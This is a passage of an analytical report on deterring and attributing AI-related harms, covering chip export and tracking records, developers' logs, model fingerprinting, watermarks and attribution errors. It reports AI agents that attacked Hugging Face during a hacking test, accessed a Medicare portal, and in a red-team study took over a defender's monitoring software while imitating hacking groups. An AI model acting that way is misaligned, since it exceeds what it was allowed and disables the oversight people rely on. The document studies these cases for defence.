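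A laboratory could test the snippet result with the numbers from the smallest game. In each round an attacker decides in private whether to attack. An attack earns it 10 points, and punishment costs it 30. An attack costs the defender 20 points. Punishing an attacker that did it returns 5, and punishing one that didn't costs 5, so the defender should punish when guilt is at least as likely as not. It may punish only after an alarm or a marker. Everyone knows the rules, and players change partners every round so that nobody can build a reputation. Four groups would see different evidence:

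| Evidence | Predicted attack probability | Predicted share of ambiguous alarms punished |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 75% of attacks and 25% of rounds without one | 25% | 67% |
| The same, but a third of the attacks that raise the alarm carry a certain marker instead | 33% | 33% |
| The alarm is unchanged, and attacks that used to go unnoticed carry the marker | 25% | 17% |
| 40% of all attacks carry the marker instead of raising the alarm | 0% | 0% |

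If more informative evidence always deterred better, attacks would fall in the second row. If attacks don't rise there, the last column shows whether the defenders failed to become more lenient, as the experiments on noisy punishment suggest, or became more lenient without the attackers noticing.

Detecting a difference as small as 25% versus 33% with 80% probability takes about 460 independent decisions per group. Decisions by one person tend to be alike, and if differences between people accounted for a fifth of the variation, the test would need roughly 100 attackers making 40 decisions each. If an attack earns 13.5 points instead of 10 and the marker appears in 40% of attacks, the predicted probabilities become 25% and 42%, and about 120 independent decisions per group are enough.

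The Iranian example needs two attackers and a lower threshold, because no player would notice that suspicion of Israel is one point above 75%. If punishing the right attacker earns 3 points and punishing the wrong one costs 7, the threshold is 70% and the predictions hold with more room. With player A in Israel's place, B in Saudi Arabia's, and A's high gain set at 0.9 of the penalty, they are:

| Evidence about A | A's attack probability | B's attack probability |
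|---|---|---|
| The defender misses a third of A's attacks | 80% | 50% |
| It notices them, but they look like B's | 100% | 100% |
| It notices them, and they look like A's | 39% | 50% |

These differences are so large that a few dozen people in each role might be enough to show them. Both sets of predictions are calculated from the model and do not appear in Baliga and colleagues' article.

Players in such experiments rarely match predicted proportions exactly, so the direction of each change would matter more than its size. A positive result would show that ordinary people can fall into the trap when they play for small sums and are told exactly how reliable the evidence is. States seldom know that much about each other's forensics. Testing whether they also fall into the trap would require a change in evidence that some attackers learned about and others didn't.

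## Compute records and developers' logs

Compute records show where AI chips are, who rents them and what large training runs they perform. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. One company makes the chips, another may house and power them, and a third may rent them, so a forbidden training run is harder to hide than a computer intrusion. Developers' logs list the instructions an AI system received and the actions it took. These logs matter more now that companies let AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, work on the internet.

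A record can reveal a forbidden act that would otherwise go unnoticed, and it can help identify who was responsible. As the Iranian example showed, a defender that gets better at detecting such acts but not at identifying who committed them may end up worse off.

### What is on record at the end of 2026

Chip sales leave the most detailed records. American exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and the licence files show who is buying how many. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to the internet company Tencent, but none had shipped.

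Since 19 November exporters have also needed a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter then has to file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must name the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date.

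The same rule covers the overseas computing that came up in the distillation dispute. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the surge of chip imports into Southeast Asia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to stop such arrangements. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres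 count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer over several connected sites.

To show it had no such knowledge, a supplier must obtain and keep records of the data centre's identity checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

Chip location tracking is further behind. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Rehman (2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year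 after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, chips may not need a mechanism until the end of 2027.

Nvidia moved first, saying on 30 November that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to supply location data for government audits. The tool for this covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, far fewer than the 880,000 approved for Chinese buyers alone. Nvidia gave no start date.

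Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports of training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Agents' logs mostly stay with the developer. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised draft of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

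| Record | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reveal a forbidden act? | Whom does it name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences and sales reports | In force | Rarely, since they list approved sales | The buyer |
| Chip location | Bill pending; Nvidia's own requirement has no start date | Yes, if a chip leaves its approved country | The buyer, who may not be the smuggler |
| Cloud customer files | In force since 19 November through suppliers | Yes, if a barred customer exceeds the limit | The tenant, unless it rents through a front company |
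| Reports of training runs | In force in the EU, revoked in the US | Only if the developer reports honestly | The developer |
| Satellite images and power use | No general duty; Malaysia plans one for power use | It can suggest one | At most the owner of the site |
| Agents' logs | Kept by developers | Yes, if someone reads them | The developer and its customer |

### What a silent chip proves

Nvidia's tool is a program that customers install on their servers to send technical data to a service Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it also provides cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, that location checks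 are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

A smuggler would more likely disconnect a chip than let it report from Shenzhen. The government would then see only that the chip had stopped reporting, which is ambiguous because chips also break and honest customers reconfigure their networks. Suppose, with invented figures, that smugglers take 500 of 100,000 chips and that 90% of those stop reporting, along with 2% of the rest. That makes 450 smuggled chips among 2,440 silent ones, so any one of them has an 18% chance of having been smuggled. If every smuggled chip went silent, that chance would rise only to 20%. Halving the innocent failures instead would raise it to 31%. Reducing false alarms again helps more than improving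 detection, although a buyer whose whole shipment goes silent at once is far more suspect than these averages suggest.

The Chip Security Act may not require location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible mechanisms. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, reads the March text as letting the Commerce Department choose any one of them. She also objects that the text refers to "periodic" inspections, not unannounced ones. Advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to fill empty racks with borrowed chips, so an announced inspection would detect less smuggling than an unannounced one, though it would clear honest buyers equally well.

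The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Smugglers respond to what they believe the government can see, so the association's public doubts may have helped them.

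The registered buyer named in a location record may have lawfully resold the chips to a company that smuggled them, or lost them to thieves. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also require manufacturers to pass on credible information about diversion, which could help distinguish these cases.

### A customer file and a satellite image

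The location of a chip doesn't show who uses it, because a tenant can rent it from another continent. A cloud provider's customer file can show that a particular company rented 5,000 chips for three months. If that company was barred from renting them, the file reveals both the violation and who committed it. The file can also clear a tenant that used its chips for something harmless. Under the rules that Baliga and colleagues derive, neither exposing a violator in this way nor clearing a harmless tenant makes anyone more likely to attack.

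Satellite images and electricity data may show that a building draws enough power for tens of thousands of chips, but not whether the tenant is a bank, a film studio or a company training a forbidden model. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Without customer names, those disclosures would also reveal large clusters without identifying their users.

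The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose satellites show 100 large clusters, and ten of them hold forbidden training runs, so each cluster has a 10% chance of holding one. If customer files show that 80 of the others are harmless, the chance for each of the remaining 20 rises to 50%. But if two companies are equally likely to be behind each forbidden run, the chance that a given company is running one at a given cluster is only 25%, so a government that punishes at 50% would still punish neither.

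Unnamed clusters therefore deter little, but in Baliga and colleagues' model they do harm only under certain conditions. If the government had noticed nothing at these sites before and punishes nobody on the new evidence, every company's risk stays the same. But suppose company B was the only one known to use large data centres in a certain country. If satellites then reveal clusters that company A has rented there through front companies, B gains the same cover that Saudi Arabia did in the Iran case.

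Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a compatible ranking from the technical side. Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, asks how states could check compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. It separates two tasks: checking that declared uses are what their owners claim, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. They propose six layers of checks:

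- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They also warn that it will probably be possible to circumvent the first three layers until engineers solve many open problems, whereas whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation.

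### When only the cooperative keep records

In the smallest game, customer files and chip registers help even if they cover only the innocent, because clearing the innocent makes everyone else more suspect. This matters because customer files exist only where a provider keeps them and registers cover only registered chips, so violators may go elsewhere.

In this example, the attacker is a company whose gain from a forbidden training run would equal a third of the penalty, and the alarm is a cluster that the government can't explain. As before, the alarm follows 75% of violations and also occurs 25% of the time when there is no violation. Some clouds keep reliable customer files, which the government checks after an alarm. The next table gives the attack probability in two cases. The calculation does not appear in Baliga and colleagues' article.

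| Share of honest use on recorded clouds | Violators use recorded clouds as often as honest firms do | Violators always avoid recorded clouds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 14% |
| 75% | 0% | 8% |

In the middle column, the files remove guilty and innocent cases from the unexplained clusters in equal proportion. The remaining clusters are as suspect as before, so attacks stay at 25% until the files cover 44% of use, when the certain risk of exposure exceeds the gain and attacks stop. In the right-hand column, the files expose no one, but they remove honest companies from the unexplained clusters and leave violators in them. The government therefore becomes more willing to punish users of the remaining clusters. As a result, low coverage deters better when violators avoid the records than when they don't.

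This also explains why partial records need not backfire as the North Korean snippet did. A customer file can prove either guilt or innocence, while the snippet could prove only guilt, and only in some cases.

Honest companies also gain a reason to use recorded clouds, since that is how they avoid suspicion. Some will still stay away to protect trade secrets, or because they don't want an American agency to know their plans. Under the November rule, if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier has to treat the refusal as a warning and resolve the doubt before it ships. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the consequence more strongly, as a presumption that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Baker and colleagues mention a similar convention in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can take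 a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That inference becomes safer as more of the honest companies share their records.

All of this assumes that the government still notices unrecorded clusters, but it may miss smuggled chips in an unregistered building. Suppose half of honest use is on recorded clouds, but violators can hide so well that only 40% of their runs raise an alarm. A violation then adds at most 27.5 percentage points to a company's risk of punishment. The company gains a third of the penalty by violating, so it violates every time. If hiding costs the company a tenth of the penalty, its net gain falls to 23% of the penalty and the threat works again, with an attack probability of 24%. Export controls make hidden computing more expensive, so they support deterrence even when the hidden chips don't appear in the records.

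According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese chip-smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The Senate bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Insiders can reveal an act and who was behind it without a register, but Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

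Identifying a suspect doesn't guarantee a penalty either. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and large Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't put the company on its Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. The third view explains this delay better than a shortage of records does.

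### Provider, tenant and state

When a data centre hosts a forbidden training run, the government can blame the provider, the tenant or the state behind either of them. The provider is the easiest to find because it owns the building. The November rule puts the duty on those who supply and run the data centre, so a government that can't name the tenant can still punish someone.

Clarke and Knake's proposal to blame governments for cyberattacks from their territory has a similar logic. Baliga and colleagues' objection to it is weaker for a cloud provider, which can check its customers before it lets them in. But a provider that checks carefully can still be deceived by a front company, and if it expects the same punishment whether it checks or not, it has no reason to check. The threat of punishment works only if the government can tell a deceived provider from a careless or complicit one.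 Records of identity checks are evidence of which kind of provider it is.

Under the law, a supplier "knows" of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A prosecutor therefore needn't show that the supplier was certain who its customer's customers were.

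BIS also maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although many companies had thought it was allowed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Punishing conduct that looked lawful at the time can't deter that conduct, and it may weaken future deterrence if companies conclude that following the published rules doesn't protect them.

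Blaming a state is harder still. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, separate three levels of attribution for cyber operations that AI carries out:

1. Technical attribution establishes which state's system acted, from evidence such as code, infrastructure and timing.
2. Operational attribution establishes who deployed it, from a record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
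3. Command attribution establishes who is answerable for the order, meaning a commander who knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

A finding at one level does not imply a finding at the next. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence on Stuxnet as strong, but no public record shows which unit or commander authorised it. For Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that US agencies attribute to China, they rate even the technical evidence as weak, because the intruders mostly used tools already on their victims' machines.

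Doubt accumulates from one level to the next. Suppose a government is 90% sure which system acted, 80% sure who operated it if that is right, and 50% sure that the state ordered the act if both are right. It is then only 36% sure that the state ordered the act. On that evidence, it might punish the operator but not the state.

Most compute records help at the first two levels. A sales file shows who owns the hardware, and a customer file shows who rented it, but neither shows whether a ministry ordered the activity. In the distillation dispute, American agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, but did not claim that it directed them. The November rule doesn't require evidence of government direction, because the location of the parent company's headquarters is sufficient. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it means that a company's independence from its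 government doesn't count in its favor.

Malik and colleagues, writing about states and their military commands, observe that the state that deployed a system can always determine internally who authorised it and what it was meant to do, while outsiders may never find out. This applies equally to companies.

### Who knew first

Two incidents in 2026 show how much this matters when AI agents act in ways their developers did not intend. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the traffic didn't show whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability, according to its August technical report. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which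 had joined the attack. These counts presumably depended on OpenAI's records, since Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems.

In the other incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
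|---|---|---|
| The agents acted | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| The victim's side knew of the act | By 16 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July, as a probable finding | August |
| Everyone concerned could know both the act and the actor | After 20 July | 10 September |

In July, the victim detected the attack first but could not identify the culprit, and OpenAI supplied the name. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took six to ten weeks to learn what its own agent had done, and the government learned of it between ten days and six weeks later. If the government had noticed nothing by itself, the incident was a detection failure until someone told it.

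In both cases the responsible party held the decisive evidence. The models in the earlier sections leave this possibility out because they assume the defender receives a signal that the attacker can't withhold. A developer can choose whether to search its logs and whether to report what it finds. Deterrence can matter even if no one at OpenAI wanted either incident, but the decision it would need to influence is how tightly the developer confines its agents and how closely it watches them, rather than whether to attack.

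### Making a developer reveal its own fault

Suppose that when an agent causes an incident, outsiders trace it to the developer only 20% of the time, and that the penalty is 100 units. A developer that finds the incident in its logs expects a penalty of 20 if it says nothing and 100 if it reports the incident, so it stays silent. If the government cut the penalty to 20 for developers that report, it would learn the truth more often, but the expected penalty for carelessness would still be only 20.

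A separate penalty for concealment changes this. If a developer that hides an incident faces an extra 400 units when it is found out, its expected penalty for silence is 20% of 500, or 100. It might as well report the incident and pay the full 100, which makes the expected penalty for the carelessness itself five times as high as before. (These figures are invented and ignore damage to the company's reputation.) The size of the extra penalty needed still depends on how well outsiders can trace the agent. If their chance of success were 10%, the extra penalty would have to be 900.

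A duty to report covers only incidents the developer knows about, so a developer that fears the penalty may store fewer logs or read them less often. Weeks passed before OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident, which shows how long an incident can go undiscovered even by the company with the best access. The delay doesn't show that OpenAI avoided looking. A reporting law would therefore need to specify which logs a developer must keep and how soon it must review them.

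Voluntary confession could backfire in the same way as the snippet. If governments come to expect guilty developers to confess within days, a developer that says nothing will look innocent. If a third of the guilty developers whose agents raise an alarm confess, the numbers are the same as in the snippet example, and more developers take the forbidden risk.

Logs that clear innocent developers avoid this. Suppose an attack must have come from one of five developers, all equally likely to be responsible. If three open their logs to an independent auditor who finds nothing, the probability that each of the other two is responsible rises from 20% to 50%. If those three only deny involvement, the probabilities don't change, since a guilty developer would deny it too. The audit clears them only if the auditor knows that the logs are complete.

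People who work on AI security rank such arrangements highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what matters most. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets came first, systems for sharing information about incidents came second, and frameworks for controlling and auditing what agents may do came third. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell audits or monitoring tools, and the team had outside reviewers look for bias.

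Even a strict logging law would leave a gap when no developer is running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own machines, where only the user has any logs. An investigator then has to work from the output or the model itself.

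## Model fingerprints and watermarks

Without logs, an investigator may still have a text, a series of requests from an AI agent, or a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A model fingerprint is a property of the weights or of the model's answers that lets a tester identify the model or one it descends from. Fingerprints arise unplanned in training, whereas a provider deliberately adds a watermark to its output.

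Both kinds of evidence concern the model. Deterrence depends on finding the person, company or state that used it.

### Comparing two models' weights

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compare models without asking them anything. They use one grid of weights from each layer, the gate matrix, which controls how strongly different signals pass through that layer. The comparison has four steps:

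1. For each layer, the tester calculates how strongly the gate matrix amplifies signals along each of its main directions, and keeps the 128 largest values.
2. The tester turns these values into one number for how widely the strength is spread. It is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and 128 if all directions are equally strong.
3. The tester divides the layers into eight consecutive groups and averages the numbers in each. Models with different numbers of layers then have fingerprints of the same length.
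4. The similarity of two models is the square of the correlation between their eight numbers, which lies between 0 and 1.

He and colleagues tested this on 29 pairs of models. Nine pairs were close relatives, such as a model and a version retrained to follow instructions, and their similarity was at least 0.97. Six pairs involved compressed, trimmed or retrained copies, which scored at least 0.91, even when trimming had removed six of a model's 32 layers. The 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23.

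That gap is wide, but the test included only 14 unrelated pairs. A test that wrongly matched 19% of unrelated pairs would still have a 5% chance of getting all 14 right. He and colleagues also assembled a larger set with 90 unrelated pairs, where a false-match rate of 1% would produce about one mistake.

Models can also be related to different degrees. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) examined more than 110 pairs of open-weight models that had independent origins, came from one series in different sizes, or descended from the same base model. Earlier weight tests could detect a shared base but often confused independent models with members of one series. Chen and colleagues separated the three groups by comparing the overall size of the weights from layer to layer. That measure stays near 1 for any two descendants of the same base, so they added a second that compares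 the directions in which the matrices act. Retraining a Llama model on a tenth of a dataset lowered its score against the original to 0.976, and retraining it on the whole dataset lowered the score to 0.889. In principle, an investigator could use the second measure to check whether two seized copies contain the same private modifications, which would be better evidence of a common owner than a shared base.

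Comparing weights can identify the model another was built from, but not the model whose answers it was trained on. One of the altered copies in He and colleagues' test was a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own larger model, R1. It still scored 0.98 against Qwen. If a laboratory trained one of its own models on Claude's answers, the weights would match the laboratory's earlier models, so comparing weights could neither confirm nor refute the distillation accusations of 2026.

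### Comparing answers

The developers of closed models don't release their weights, so an outsider can study only the answers. These vary even when the question doesn't, because providers let their models choose words with some randomness. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, found that a modest reduction in this randomness changed the answers slightly more than switching to another model of the same family did. Their test, DistDNA, therefore compares whole sets of answers:

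1. The tester builds a library by putting the same 20 questions to 115 models, four times each, under eight different randomness settings. That makes 640 answers per model.
2. A separate program converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning.
3. The tester puts the 20 questions to the unknown model, again four times each.
4. For each question, the tester measures the distance between the unknown model's answers and each set in the library, and then averages over the questions.
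5. The library model with the closest set is the tester's answer.

Choosing the closest set identified the right model 81.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. When Hu and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the library, accuracy rose to 89.9%. The task was hard because the 115 candidates included many nearly identical models, such as nine copies of one small model that differ only in the random numbers used in training.

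Confusing near-twins matters less for deterrence, which requires identifying the developer but not the exact version. Hu and colleagues also tested 86 commercial services from six families: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.AI's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax and Google's Gemma. The nearest match was the right service in 448 of 516 trials. In 63 of the 68 errors, the test confused two members of the same family, so it found the right family 99% of the time.

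The victim of an intrusion may not be able to ask the intruder's model 20 open questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes a test for AI agents that visit a website. The site shows multiple-choice questions about preferences in place of a CAPTCHA. Asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna always chose blue, while two Chinese models always chose red. With ten such questions, the test picked the right model from 25 candidates 99.0% of the time. The paper presents the test as something a hostile website might use, but a victim could use it too. Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agents were attacking it in July, might have identified the model this way if the agents had answered the questions and the test had covered their model.

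### When the right model is not in the library

These accuracy figures assume that the true model is one of the candidates. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of 24 models inside coding agents, notes that a test without an "unknown" option assigns every query to some model in its library, even one that came from a model outside it. The missing models may be the most important ones for deterrence, because neither a company that secretly trains a forbidden model nor a state's hacking unit will offer its model to testers.

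A tester can add an "unknown" option by rejecting weak matches. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which works with pools of 12 and 27 candidates, accepts its best guess only if that guess leads the runner-up by a set margin. Hu and colleagues tested rejection with 24 models in the library and six outside it, rotating which models were missing. They compared a simple distance limit with a filter they trained to spot unfamiliar models. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the chance that a named model is the right one if half of all the models that come up for testing are in the library.

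| Rule for rejecting matches | Absent models wrongly matched | Library models rejected | Library models correctly named | Named model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on distance | 83.5% | 5.0% | 83.0% | 47% |
| Trained filter, lenient | 52.2% | 3.8% | 86.4% | 58% |
| Trained filter, stricter | 35.5% | 7.3% | 84.8% | 66% |
| Trained filter, strictest | 18.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% | 78% |

A defender that requires 50% certainty before punishing could not act on the simple limit alone, and one that requires 75% could act only on the strictest filter. *FLIPS* (2026), which tries to distinguish separate instances of models, reports weaker results. It flagged 41.1% of the instances it had not seen before, and only 22.9% of its flags were correct.

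Hu and colleagues warn that a false attribution can cause legal and reputational harm, especially when the true model is missing from the library. They ask for supporting documents or evidence from the weights before anyone acts on a match, and for a way to contest the match.

### Two hundred candidates

Even a good test produces false matches when there are many candidate models. Suppose a test compares an output with one model at a time and wrongly reports a match for 1% of the models that did not produce it. That is accurate enough to check a single claim, such as whether an online service runs the model it advertises. But if the test is run against a library of 200 models and none of them is the source, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

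If the true model is in the library and always matches, other models will usually match too. The right-hand column below gives an investigator's chance of finding the true model by picking one of the matches at random. All figures are illustrative and assume that mistakes are independent.

| Models in the library | At least one false match, if the true model is absent | Investigator picks the true model, if it is present |
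|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 96% |
| 50 | 39% | 79% |
| 200 | 87% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |

With 200 candidates, keeping the chance of any false match at 1% requires a false-match rate of about one in 20,000 per comparison. To be confident of that rate, a tester would need roughly 60,000 comparisons of unrelated models without a mistake, whereas the larger set in He et al. has 90.

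In practice, errors cluster among related models instead of occurring independently. In the test of 86 services, more than half of the errors were confusions between closely related GLM models. Clustering makes a false match somewhere in the library less likely than if errors were independent, but it does not protect a company whose model resembles the culprit's.

Searches of face databases raise the same problem. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) explains that NIST, the US standards agency, counts two errors separately in its evaluations. One is matching someone who is not in the database to a person who is, and the other is failing to find someone who is there. A single accuracy figure for a model fingerprint does not show how often each kind of error occurs.

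Investigators therefore do better if they use other evidence to shorten the list of suspects before running the test. With five suspects instead of 200, the chance of a false match falls to about 5%. Compute records can help because they show which companies had enough chips to train the model.

### From the model to its user

If an investigator knows for certain which model wrote a fraudulent message, and only the developer runs that model, the next step is to check the developer's customer records, which may lead to an account. If the model is open-weight, anyone could have run it.

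Identifying the model used in an attack may add little evidence about who was responsible. If ten hacking groups are equally likely to have carried out the attack, each has a 10% probability of being responsible. If all ten use the same open-weight model equally often, identifying that model leaves each group at 10%. If one group uses it twice as often as each of the others, that group's probability rises to 18% under Bayes' rule. Identifying the model would be conclusive only if just one of the groups had it.

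The model may not be the cause of the harm either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that what an investigator can conclude depends on what they can obtain. In their invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

- The model's provider has the weights and training data. It traces the behaviour to tampered training examples, with high confidence.
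- The firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the assistant consulted. It can reconstruct much of what happened and rule out some causes, with medium confidence.
- The regulator has only inputs and outputs. It can show that the assistant repeatedly did harm, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in what someone fed it.

The regulator then learns that the provider has updated the model since the incident. This is also a problem for fingerprints taken from answers, because a tester can question only the current version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the version and settings that produced it. They acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework on real investigations.

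They also cite the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. But an amendment has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### When hackers lose their habits

Investigators often tell hacking groups apart by habits such as their preferred techniques. Balassone and colleagues had AI agents running on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, imitate five known groups, of which three were Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. In each role, the agents attacked two simulated networks, once against each of two AI defenders, for a total of 20 runs.

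The agents' first steps were the same in all 20 runs, whichever group they were imitating. In ten runs they got deep into the network, and 55% to 80% of the techniques they used matched the imitated group's published profile. In the other ten, barriers between parts of the network contained them early, and they used only a small part of the profile. In eight of the ten successful runs, the agents also took over the defender's monitoring software, a step that none of the profiles included.

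The experiment thus points to two threats to attribution. First, attackers who use the same agents come to look alike. Suppose A and B attack equally often, and a certain style appears in 90% of A's attacks and 10% of B's. An attack in that style is 90% likely to be A's. If both switch to agents that leave the same traces, the probability falls to 50%, and a defender that requires 75% certainty can no longer punish either. Second, an attacker may deliberately imitate another group, so that the traces point to the wrong one. This is worse for a defender that trusts the traces, because it may punish an innocent party.

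The evidence that agents can successfully imitate hacking groups is weaker than the evidence that agents look alike. Balassone and colleagues measured how many techniques matched a group's profile, but did not test whether experienced analysts would blame the wrong group. Hacking groups share many techniques, so the match rates would be more informative alongside the rates for the other four profiles. The agents did not copy the groups' custom malware or encrypted communications, which analysts could still use as clues. All the main runs used one attacking model in one agent framework, although a preliminary check in another framework reproduced two of the five groups. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company that develops such agents.

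Agents may also leave a clue that human hackers don't, which is the model they run on. If the model is closed, its developer's records may identify the customer, which could be better evidence than a hacker's habits. Identifying an open-weight model gives the victim almost no evidence of who used it, and the victim can no longer rely on the hacker's habits either.

### How a text watermark works

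A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and usually has several suitable candidates. A text watermark influences the choice between them. A scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, works roughly like this:

1. Before each new token, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding token to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens.
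2. The software makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, because the text still makes sense.
3. Later, a detector with the same key sorts the vocabulary again at every step and counts the green tokens in a text.

Suppose a watermark makes a model favor "green" tokens, which are a different half of the vocabulary at each step. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. The watermark is unreliable in short texts, because an unmarked message of 20 tokens would contain 14 or more green ones about 6% of the time. It is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation.

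A provider could use a different key for each customer, so that a mark would point to an account as well as a model. But checking a text against every key brings back the problem of many candidates. With a million customers, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has a little under a 1% chance of containing 140 or more green tokens under at least one customer's key.

Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that it was using a watermark called SynthID on text from its Gemini models. It had compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked answers and found no noticeable difference in quality. OpenAI confirmed in August 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but had not released it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make users apply a watermark, because they run the model with their own software.

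### What the law requires

China, the EU and California have all made some form of hidden marking compulsory.

| Rules | Start | Output covered | What the hidden mark must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | That AI made it, the provider's name or code, and a number for the item |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with a short transition for systems already on the market | Text, images, audio and video | That AI made or altered it |
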